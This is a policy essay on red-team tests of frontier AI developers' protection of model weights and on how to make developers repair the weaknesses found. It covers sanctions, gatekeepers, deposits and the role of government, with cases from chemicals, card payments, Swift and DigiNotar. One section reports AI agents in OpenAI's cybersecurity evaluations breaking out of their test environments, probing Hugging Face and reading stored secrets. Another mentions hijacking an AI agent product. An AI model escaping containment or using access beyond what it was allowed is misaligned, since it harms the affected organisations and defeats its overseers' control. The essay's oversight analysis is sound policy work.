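Suppose the developer also keeps a backup of the weights with a cloud company that belongs to one of the other five. The red team may use the contractor's account to show that it can open the backup, because the developer controls that storage. It then discovers a management tool that belongs to the cloud company and might lead to other copies. A real intruder would continue, but the red team must stop because it has no permission to go further. The report should list this as an untested route, so that nobody mistakes the lack of a finding for evidence of security.

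The developer's lawyers suggest replacing the written report with a spoken briefing. The organiser refuses, because its staff need a written record to check the repair against. Suppose the managers then postpone the repair and an intruder steals the weights five weeks later. Investors sue the company, and the court orders it to produce the report, which shows that the managers knew about the route. If they had cut off the contractors' access in the first week, the same report would have helped their defence.

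## Making developers repair what a test finds

A lawsuit can punish a company that left a known weakness open, but only after a thief has used it. To get the weakness fixed before then, an organiser has to make delay worse for the developer than repair. Other industries have tried this with codes of conduct, fines and public exposure. The strongest pressure came from businesses that could refuse to deal with the offender, but few of a frontier developer's partners are both able and willing to do that.

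### When a repair pays

A company that considers only its own money will repair a weakness if

C < L + p × S

Here C is the cost of the repair, including any delay, and L is the expected loss that the company itself avoids by making the repair. The chance that someone finds out if the company does nothing is p, and the sanction that follows is S.

Suppose, with invented figures, that C is $300 million, L is $100 million and p is 0.5. Without a sanction, the company saves $200 million by leaving the weakness open. Because the company has a 50% chance of escaping the sanction, S must exceed $400 million to change its decision.

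This calculation excludes harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, a theft of the weights cost the developer $1 billion and society as a whole $10 billion. A repair that lowered the chance of theft by 10 percentage points would be worth $100 million to the developer and $1 billion to society as a whole. Society would gain more than three times what the repair cost, but the developer would still refuse to make it. Only a law or contract that made the developer pay for some of the outside harm would add that harm to the calculation, by raising L.

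An organiser can also change the other terms. A second test after the repair deadline would bring p close to 1, which would halve the necessary sanction to just over $200 million. The test would be cheap by comparison, at the $3 million assumed earlier. Lowering C also reduces the necessary sanction, and the borrowed engineer did this by finding a way to shorten the delay from eight weeks to three.

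The sanction, S, is harder to raise because a member can leave. If resigning from the industry body costs a developer $50 million in lost reputation and information, it will resign rather than pay a $400 million fine. Unless the contract binds members after they leave, the largest sanction the body can enforce is therefore $50 million, even if its rules allow more.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

Employees can warn their managers about a weakness, but they can rarely impose a sanction. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how weak this pressure can be. In July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their test environments and into Hugging Face. The incident began with badly contained models, not with hackers looking for weights, but it also exposed weaknesses in the company's defences. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents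 entered OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

The agents were already probing Hugging Face in May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Around the same time, an internal team noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue. Sabin quotes OpenAI's later admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

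*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the New York Times report on the ignored staff warnings. Two employees emailed senior executives to warn that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no further safeguards followed.

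Outside researchers described a similar reception, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). In July the security company Hacktron reported a way into OpenAI's systems that could have exposed employees' internal messages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, belittled the researchers' efforts, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. The foundation made little progress through the official channel until one of the researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

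A spokesman for OpenAI told the newspaper that the company takes every report seriously and acts on outside findings immediately, though he accepted that it needed to move faster. Some of the accusers are anonymous, and the researchers had reason to want larger rewards. Large companies also receive many warnings that come to nothing, so a case that attracted attention because it ended badly can't show how often managers ignore good advice. It does show one reason they might. The reported objection was a release date, which is also why the managers in the invented case object to an eight-week repair.

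OpenAI accepted much greater delays after the damage became public. By late September it had paused training of its most advanced models and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 凤凰网 reports. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it, and Duball describes a class action over the break-in. Marcus expects the ignored warnings to become a central exhibit in such lawsuits. The executives may therefore have underestimated L. But a secret theft of weights might never lead to an investigation or a lawsuit.

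### A code without sanctions

The chemical industry tried adding pressure from competitors. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

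Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but no targets for results. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, and a company could satisfy this by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, the chief executive signed the assessment, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

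*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this was enough. King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical facilities had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they expected from its size and type of production.

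The dirtier companies were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than other companies relative to their part of the industry. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. From 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at much the same pace.

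Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years, so the association could have pointed to real progress during its programme, even though non-members contributed more than their share of the reduction. However, the study's models explained only a small part of the variation between companies, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully.

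King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless companies look alike. This is a serious risk for AI. A developer could cite its membership of a testing body whenever a customer or legislator asked about security, and so face less pressure to repair its network than if the body did not exist.

The industry responded that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research with directly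 helping to improve the programme.

Later studies of the period before certification reached mixed conclusions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) count their result, like that of King and Lenox, among the evidence that such programmes can be counterproductive. However, the same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about workplace safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

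The repair condition may explain the contrast. Accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, so a company that prevents them saves its own money, while pollution mostly harms people nearby. The theft of a model's weights falls between the two, since it would hurt the developer badly but others even more.

### Fines passed down by contract

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard show that a private industry can collect large penalties without a special law. A shop that accepts cards has a contract with a bank, and the bank has a contract with the network. If the shop breaks the industry's security standard, introduced in 2004, and loses customers' card numbers, the network penalises the bank. The bank then recovers the money from the shop under its contract with the shop. Each bank therefore has a financial reason to check whether its shops are secure.

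Certification has been a poor guide to whether companies are secure. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for other businesses, passed its assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that intruders had stolen vast amounts of card data. The retailer Target received its certificate in September 2013, about two months before hackers began copying some 40 million card numbers from its tills. Visa argued in 2009 that no company had ever been fully compliant when it was breached. That may have been true, since a company's network changes after the assessors leave. But Visa's argument also meant that no breach could count as evidence against the standard.

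The networks can also stop a company from handling their cards, which is a heavier penalty than a fine. In 2005 Visa and American Express decided to cut off CardSystems Solutions, a processor that had exposed up to 40 million card accounts, and its owners soon sold it. Visa took Heartland, a much larger processor, off its list of approved processors but let it keep handling cards, and restored it within months. Cutting off a large processor would have disrupted thousands of shops and cost the network fees.

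An AI body could copy the chain of contracts, but would find it harder to detect failures. When thieves use stolen cards, banks can compare the victims' purchases to find the shop they had in common, so a careless shop is likely to pay eventually. Nobody can trace a stolen model in the same way, so fines that depend on a theft being discovered would rarely be imposed. An AI body would have to penalise developers for not repairing the flaws a test finds instead.

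### Showing partners who has not complied

In February 2016, thieves broke into Bangladesh Bank's computers and used its connection to Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from the bank's account in New York. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million reached the Philippines. Swift did not control the computers the thieves had broken into.

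Swift introduced its Customer Security Programme the same year. Swift says banks must confirm every year that they comply with a list of mandatory controls, while other controls are only recommended. Banks had to submit their first declarations by the end of 2017. If they did not, Swift could, from January 2018, report a supervised bank to its supervisor, and a user without a supervisor to the institutions with which it exchanged messages, according to Finextra's *Swift publishes policy guidance for self-administered customer security controls*.

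The programme has since become stricter. According to Swift's *Submit KYC security attestation*, a bank now risks being reported if it breaks a mandatory control, skips an independent assessment or connects through a provider that does not comply. Supervisors can see these failures in real time. Other banks can ask to see a partner's declaration, and Swift advises them on how to handle a partner that falls short. A small bank that relies on a larger one for its dollar payments has good reason to share its declaration when the larger bank asks.

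The weak point is the quality of the declarations. Swift lets a bank use its own compliance, risk or internal audit staff for the "independent" assessment, and although they may be independent of the engineers who run the system, they work for the same bank.

A testing body for AI could also make repairs visible, with better evidence that they were done. After a repeat test, the organiser could record in one line whether the developer had fixed every serious weakness by the agreed date. A cloud company or a large customer could ask to see that line, which would not describe the weaknesses or how to reach them. Before sharing it, as with a grade, the organiser should give the developer time to block the most dangerous route of attack.

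### How browsers closed DigiNotar

The harshest private sanction among these examples put DigiNotar out of business within weeks. The company, founded in the Netherlands in 1998, sold digital certificates, which prove to a web browser that a site is genuine. A certificate is useful only if browsers trust its issuer. In 2011, hundreds of issuers could trade as long as they met the browser makers' conditions, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011).

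DigiNotar met those conditions. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008) audited it, with the usual caution that errors might go undetected and that later changes could invalidate the conclusions. In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, an online discussion opened by Schultze (2011), a Mozilla employee confirmed that a newer certificate of compliance dated from November 2010.

An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network seven months later, on 17 June 2011. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. The company kept its certificate servers in a highly secured room, on a part of the network that nobody could reach directly from the internet. But the firewall between that part and the rest of the network had many exceptions. The intruder moved from the public web servers to the office network and then, on 1 July, to the certificate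 servers. From 10 July the intruder issued at least 531 false certificates. This path resembles the one in the invented case, which an auditor could easily have overlooked.

DigiNotar discovered false certificates on 19 July, cancelled those it knew about and hired investigators. By the end of the month, it believed it had contained the attack. But someone was using a false Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. The public learned of it only on 28 August, after a Gmail user there reported a browser warning on a support forum.

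Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, permanently withdrew its trust in DigiNotar within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives the reasons: DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Other browser makers took similar steps. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

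Earlier that year Mozilla had treated another certificate seller, Comodo, much more gently after a similar attack, because Comodo reported its false certificates at once. The contrast gave other sellers a reason to report their own mistakes, and one reader commented under Mozilla's announcement that punishing Comodo equally would have taught companies to hide them. An AI body should likewise reserve its heaviest sanction for a developer that conceals a weakness or refuses to repair it. If it punished developers for what a red team found, they would try to make the tests easier.

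Even the browser makers hesitated when rejecting certificates would hurt their users or an important customer. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar had issued for the government, and it removed the exemption after the government withdrew its assurance that they were safe. Nico van Eijk, a professor of information law, writes in Computers & Law (2013) that the government also persuaded Microsoft to delay an update that would have blocked the certificates. Officials feared that public services would stop working, so they accepted some risk to citizens while they found new suppliers.

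The auditors were harder to punish. In Schultze's discussion, one participant proposed that Mozilla refuse an auditor's reports for six months after a company it had certified was hacked, twelve months after a second case and permanently after a third. This would give auditors something to lose besides repeat business. However, an automatic penalty would be unfair to red teams, since a good team can miss an attack route that a state later finds.

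### The gatekeeper condition

CardSystems and DigiNotar each depended on a gatekeeper, a company that could put them out of business by refusing to deal with them. Visa did not need CardSystems, and browser makers did not need DigiNotar because websites could buy certificates elsewhere. Swift's programme relies on banks and supervisors to play a similar role. Responsible Care had no gatekeeper, since a chemical company could leave the association and keep selling chemicals. For nuclear utilities, the regulator was the gatekeeper, and their mutual insurer had a milder form of the same power.

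A gatekeeper also needs good evidence and must be able to bear the consequences of refusing a company. Visa's treatment of Heartland suggests that the largest companies, whose failures would do the most damage, are also the hardest to cut off. The gatekeepers acted against CardSystems and DigiNotar only after a theft or fraud had provided the evidence.

This timing would be much worse for AI, because nobody can revoke a stolen copy of a model's weights the way a browser maker can stop accepting a false certificate or a bank can cancel a stolen card. The gatekeeper would have to refuse based only on a test result, before anything had visibly gone wrong. It would lose business immediately to prevent a theft that might never happen, and would need to trust the organiser's judgement.

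### Who could refuse a frontier developer

| Possible gatekeeper | Effect of a refusal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Could stop a developer that rents its computers from training or serving models | Often an investor or competitor |
| Chip supplier | Slows expansion but leaves existing chips running | Invests in its own customers |
| Large customer | Costs the developer some income | Too small alone |
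| Insurer | Makes risk more expensive or removes cover | Developers may go without cover |
| Government as buyer | Closes a large market, perhaps including contractors | Wants the best models for itself |

Cloud companies have the most direct power, at least over developers that rent computers from them. Google, Meta and xAI run their own large data centres, so an outside cloud company would have little power over them. Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on their competitors' cloud businesses, and some of those competitors have also invested in them (Amazon and Google in Anthropic, Microsoft in OpenAI).

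A cloud company that has invested in a developer has two financial reasons not to refuse it service. Suppose the company makes $1 billion a year in profit from the developer's business. Losing that business for eight weeks would cost it about $150 million, and its shares in the developer might also fall in value. A cloud company that competes with the developer has an incentive to refuse. If Google's cloud business delayed Anthropic's next model, Google's own models would face less competition, and Anthropic could reasonably suspect that security was a pretext. A cloud company can be both an investor and a competitor, which makes its motives hard to judge from outside.

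This problem comes mainly from the cloud company's discretion, so a contract could solve most of it. The developer and the cloud company could agree in advance that no new training run will start while the organiser lists a serious weakness as overdue for repair. The organiser's independent directors would decide when to remove the weakness from the list. The cloud company would then have no discretion to abuse, but it would still have to honour a clause that cost it money.

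Chip suppliers are less promising. Nvidia sells to nearly all the leading developers, and cutting off supply would hurt a company that was building new data centres. But the company could keep using the chips it already owned, and Google designs its own. Nvidia is also unlikely to refuse its customers. It has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and when it signed the unenforceable Joint Commitment in September alongside five AI developers, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that they were "moving together as one", as Duball reports.

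Large customers have fewer conflicts of interest. Banks in the EU already have to manage the risks that their technology suppliers create, so they could ask developers for evidence of completed repairs. But each customer is too small to put much financial pressure on a developer. If a bank's contract brings a developer $20 million a year in profit, ten such banks would have to withhold their business for two years to cost it $400 million. Competition law restricts joint refusals to buy, so the banks could not safely agree to do this together. Stolen weights also mainly endanger people other than the customer. A bank worries more about its own data, and might accept a developer that protected that data well but its model weights badly.

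Insurance can weaken or strengthen a developer's incentive to make a repair. If an insurer covers the developer's loss from a theft and charges the same premium whether or not the developer makes the repair, the developer's own L falls almost to zero and it has less reason to act. If the repair lowers the premium by the full $100 million in expected losses it prevents, the developer has the same incentive as it would without insurance. An insurer adds to that incentive only when it also covers harm to outsiders for which the developer is legally liable. That liability is uncertain, and an insurer would struggle to price it. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus for investors, according to Duball. Large developers could also decide to bear the risk themselves.

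Governments could refuse to buy a model until its developer has completed the repair, and could require their contractors to do the same. The US military already writes cybersecurity requirements into its suppliers' contracts. A government usually owns no stake in the developer and sells no rival model, so it has the fewest conflicts of interest of the five. But the Dutch government's behaviour over DigiNotar shows that a buyer has less leverage over a supplier it depends on. An army or intelligence agency that relied on the most capable model might grant an exemption rather than switch to a less capable one, especially if the security flaw had not yet led to a theft.

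None of these gatekeepers has the power over developers that browser makers had over DigiNotar. Cloud companies come closest, but only for some developers, and only if a contract binds the cloud company before a dispute begins.

### A deposit and a training clause

In the invented case, the original eight-week repair costs the developer $400 million, or $50 million a week. Assume that closing the route lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, which makes L $100 million. With a repeat test, the organiser will almost certainly notice if the developer does nothing. The sanction must then exceed $300 million, which is more than the members are likely to accept in advance.

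Under the borrowed engineer's plan, a three-week delay costs $150 million, so a sanction of just over $50 million is now enough. Suppose every member had deposited $60 million on joining, under a contract that lets the organiser keep the money if the member misses an agreed repair deadline or resigns while a repair is outstanding. The developer would then do slightly better by making the repair. Forfeited money should go to a cause outside the industry, because the other members would otherwise profit from a harsh decision.

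The margin is small. If the managers believe an early release is worth $70 million a week, the three-week repair costs $210 million and they will give up the deposit instead. The organiser could ask for a larger deposit, but members that expect to perform badly would resist.

If the developer rents its computing cluster, the training clause could get a repair made when the deposit does not. The run cannot begin until the organiser confirms that the route is closed, so the managers gain no time by refusing the repair and would probably start work on it the same day. If the developer trains in its own data centre, nobody outside the company can hold back the run, and the managers can still choose to lose the deposit rather than make the repair.

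## Speed, expertise and the division of work with government

A government could stop a training run in a developer's own data centre, which no business partner can do. Supporters of private oversight object that governments move slowly and know too little about AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that traditional regulators are unlikely to adapt quickly enough. Both objections are weaker for tests of company security than for tests of models. One central bank set up such tests in about two years, and intelligence agencies employ many of the people who know how to attack a well-defended network.

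### Announcements and first tests

| Scheme | Starting point | Milestone | Time between them | First covert test of a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Founding, July 2023 | Sharing agreement, March 2025 | 20 months | None announced |
| SAFA | Hassabis's essay, July 2026 | Planned launch, end of 2026 or early 2027 | About 6 to 8 months | None announced |
| CBEST | Official recommendation, June 2013 | Launch, June 2014 | 12 months | Finished by about mid-2015 (estimate) |
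| TIBER-EU | Publication, May 2018 | Binding EU rules, January 2025 | 80 months | Voluntary tests years before the rules |
| US testing framework | Executive order, June 2026 | Framework complete, August 2026 | 9 weeks | None, since it covers models |

In June 2013, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that the authorities and the most important financial firms work together to improve and test the firms' resistance to cyberattacks. The Bank launched CBEST a year later. Tests usually took nine to twelve months, so one that began at launch would have finished between March and June 2015. That summer the committee was still urging firms to complete their tests, so even a central bank needed time to get firms tested once the method was ready.

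The Frontier Model Forum took longer to agree on sharing information than the Bank of England took to design CBEST. By December 2026, 41 months after its founding, the Forum had not announced any covert test attack on a member's network. It was never set up to run such tests, but its record gives little reason to expect an industry body to move faster than government.

SAFA, the standards authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning, could open sooner. If it launches in January 2027, spends six months writing a handbook and finding testers, and then takes nine to twelve months to complete its first test, the results would arrive between April and July 2028, 21 to 24 months after Hassabis's essay. CBEST probably took about as long from the committee's recommendation to its first results. SAFA could save time by adapting the European handbook, but it would need contracts to obtain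 powers that financial regulators already had.

The 80 months between TIBER-EU and binding EU rules are a weaker argument against a government role than they seem, because banks could be tested before tests became compulsory across the EU. The Dutch central bank had been organising tests since 2016, two years before TIBER-EU appeared. An AI scheme could likewise begin with voluntary tests under a public authority while legislators worked on a duty to take part.

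The American executive order of 2 June 2026 produced results much faster. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials had met their deadline for completing a framework to measure whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and were discussing the next steps. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the framework, which lets developers give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the White House has kept the framework secret.

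Officials intervened before the framework was in place. De Mooy describes how an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and how OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for two weeks. The government acted within days because it already had the legal power to restrict exports and could put informal pressure on OpenAI. By contrast, the AI-ISAC required a new institution and an agreement about who would lead it, and it had no opening date more than sixteen months after the administration proposed it.

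California has also moved quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in September and published recommendations for mandatory safety standards on 18 November, though the recommendations still need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

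Ball has a better case on how quickly existing rules can change. An industry board could amend its handbook in an afternoon, for example to let red teams use a new kind of AI agent, whereas changing a law can take years. Financial regulators reduce this problem because the duty to test is set in legislation, while much of the practical detail is in a handbook that central banks can revise. A government scheme for AI could do the same.

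None of this shortens the test itself, because a covert attack takes weeks of work whoever organises it. In the hypothetical case, the repair would still take three to eight weeks of training time. An organiser with authority over the company could save more time after the test, because managers would have less opportunity to postpone the repair.

### Who has the expertise

Testing a developer's security requires knowledge of the systems that hold the weights, skill in breaking into such systems, and knowledge of what hostile states are doing. Developers are strongest in their knowledge of the systems. Their engineers know how job schedulers, storage and permissions interact in a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, and few people outside the industry have worked on anything similar. In the invented case, the engineer on loan used this knowledge to shorten the repair from eight weeks to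 three.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, employs more than 7,000 people, and its American counterpart, the NSA, which does not publish its headcount, is considerably larger. Both agencies break into foreign networks and help defend their own country's. Their staff may have little experience of AI training clusters, but they have long experience of entering unfamiliar systems without alerting the owners, and they can read secret intelligence that an industry body lacks.

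Government AI institutes are much smaller and specialise in models. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the 2024 financial year. Neither institute exists to break into a company's offices or networks, so expertise in models alone would not qualify them to run a threat-led test.

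Pay makes it hard for governments to recruit from developers. In 2025 Anthropic advertised jobs for security engineers at roughly $300,000 to $400,000 a year, not counting shares. The British institute offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, which is generous for the civil service. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. Some people accept lower pay for the mission or the access to secrets, but a government that needs a specialist in one kind of cluster may be competing with six companies for one of a few dozen people.

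People also move between developers, government and research. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. Among the contributors listed in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on California's AI law, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since gone to Anthropic, Dean Ball to OpenAI and Michael Chen to California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves spread knowledge, but an official who may soon apply for a job at a developer has the same reason to be lenient as a borrowed engineer.

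Nguyen and colleagues recommend making evaluation a career in its own right. They suggest offering scholarships in return for public service, as American intelligence agencies already do to compete with private employers, and adopting conflict-of-interest rules to stop evaluators using the job as a route to a frontier company. Their recommendation is for model testers, but it would suit red teams even better, because a red-team member who joins a developer brings detailed knowledge of how to attack its competitors.

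Small government teams can still find weaknesses that developers have missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. An attacker who combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The institute tested a product, not the company's networks, but its testers succeeded by combining ordinary software flaws with knowledge of AI. A red team at a frontier developer would need the same mix of software security skills and AI knowledge.

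The number of tests also affects how much help a government needs. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that a government can maintain deep expertise but probably cannot examine every developer and every risk continuously, so it would need private firms to handle the volume of work. In the plan's second stage, the government and a private firm would each examine every developer on five risks. With six developers, that would be 60 examinations per round.

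Testing company security would take far fewer people, since a few test managers could oversee the two tests a year that the Forum's six members would need. The number of tests is therefore a weak reason to hand oversight of them to industry, though suitable red teams would still be scarce.

### Political pressure, secrecy and leaks

A public organiser would also have weaknesses. De Mooy accepts that governments have good reason to review powerful models before release, but objects that the American process had no published criteria, defined timetable or clear way to appeal. About 100 organisations had access to restricted models, and the government had not explained how it chose them. When the rules are this vague, a company's relationship with the White House can matter more than the quality of its work.

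In company tests, officials could use the same discretion to ask for a harsher scenario at a company that had criticised the president than at one that had not. They would also receive a list of the critic's weaknesses. An organiser could limit the danger by publishing the criteria for choosing companies, scenarios and deadlines, and by letting companies appeal to someone outside the agency.

De Mooy compares this with export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key length above which an encryption product needed a licence, but kept its assessment methods secret. A testing authority could similarly announce that it tests every developer whose models exceed a stated threshold, and that each attack lasts at least twelve weeks, but keep its routes to the weights secret.

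One of De Mooy's remedies would need to be reversed where there is a known route to a model's weights. De Mooy wants a developer to be free to release a model if its review overruns the deadline, unless officials invoke a specific legal power. This protects the company from endless delay, but an equivalent rule for security repairs would let managers reopen access simply because the authority was slow to check the repair. It would be safer to keep a temporary restriction in place by default and give the company a quick appeal.

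Excessive secrecy can also hide whether a programme is working. De Mooy notes that, days after the president signed the June order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy wants yearly figures on how many reviews took place, how long they took and how they ended. For company tests, publishing the number and duration would be safer than publishing the outcomes.

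Intelligence agencies have a further reason for secrecy, because an agency that learns of a flaw in a widely used program can keep it for its own spying instead of reporting it to the supplier. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting it in April 2017, and within weeks the WannaCry malware used the tool to spread to computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. If a red team found a similar flaw in a scheduling tool that several developers use, the government should not be able to delay the warning to the developers for its own benefit.

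Hackers also steal files from governments. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken records from the background checks of 21.5 million people. A public authority might have better defences than an industry organiser, but the arguments for leaving the full report with the developer apply to both.

### Private bodies under a government licence

Ball's proposal tries to combine private expertise with public authority. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own standards for safety and security. A developer could choose one, undergo a yearly audit and receive a certificate. Certified developers would be immune from most lawsuits over harm that others caused by misusing their models. The private body could withdraw this protection if a developer broke the rules, and the protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or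 grossly negligent behaviour.

The proposal suits company security better than most proposals do because Ball wants to regulate companies rather than individual models. Ball thinks models change too often to be a stable basis for rules. A private body could therefore examine a company's internal processes and general approach to security, and could presumably require a threat-led test for certification. It could also pass security information between developers with less risk under competition law than if they exchanged it directly.

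Ball expects competition between the private bodies to keep costs down and encourage new methods. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a careless body's licence, which would end the legal protection of every company it certified. A cautious developer would therefore avoid a body with careless clients.

With so few frontier developers, this safeguard might be too drastic to use. If one body certified three of the six, revoking its licence would expose half the industry to lawsuits over one company's failings. Officials might hesitate, as Visa did with a large card processor. Licensed bodies would also have little work to compete for. If three of them shared two threat-led tests a year, each would organise one every 18 months, which is hardly enough to develop better methods than its rivals.

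The legal protection is also disputed. Amodei wants compliance with AI law to leave developers' ordinary liability unchanged, and Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. Ball's exchange gives developers a reason to volunteer, but it could leave a victim without compensation. It also doesn't fully fit the risk of theft, because the protection is aimed at misuse by customers, and a foreign agency running stolen weights is not a customer. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to protect a developer that passed its security test from lawsuits over a later theft.

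California has taken up part of the idea. In September, Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Ball's proposal is closely connected to California's work on AI. Ball was a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom when proposing the scheme, and a California Assembly analysis lists Fathom as the sponsor of a bill on independent assessment organisations. Gillian Hadfield, whose work on competing private regulators inspired Ball, advised the state on its November recommendations.

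The recommendations are stricter than Ball's scheme. The state would set minimum standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to prepare ways to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The published summary covers the safety of models but not attacks on the networks where developers store them.

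Ziosi describes California's existing law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, but it does not require a red team to test that protection. It also counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a quiet theft by a foreign state under that rule.

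### Government examiners with private help

ARI's blueprint puts the government in charge from the start. It would apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Federal law would set minimum standards, and government staff would test models and inspect developers' safety practices. ARI compares the inspection team to the Federal Reserve staff who continuously supervise the largest American banks.

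Private verifiers would join only if officials certified that enough competent ones existed. At first, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would both examine each risk. Later, two private verifiers could do most of this work, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. Developers would pay through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. The government would still examine some risks itself so its staff kept their skills.

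These rules resemble the changes that improved pollution audits in Gujarat, although developers would keep some choice of verifier. ARI would also investigate when two verifiers reached very different conclusions. Such investigations, like the re-checks used in Gujarat, would work less well for covert attacks.

The larger gap is that the blueprint's examinations don't cover the security of model weights. Its five risks are chemical, biological and nuclear threats, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, all of which concern what a model can do. The regulator could later add weight security as a sixth risk, but as the blueprint is written, a developer could pass every examination with poorly protected weights.

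Anthropic's chief executive has also asked for government authority over developers, including Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, proposed five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises them as risk assessments, mandatory testing by agencies or licensed organisations, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of progress. Under the second principle, the government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

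Amodei did not want the public to trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because "the defection of one company" could put everyone at risk. The argument is particularly strong for weight theft, because a developer that stays outside an industry scheme may be the easiest to steal from.

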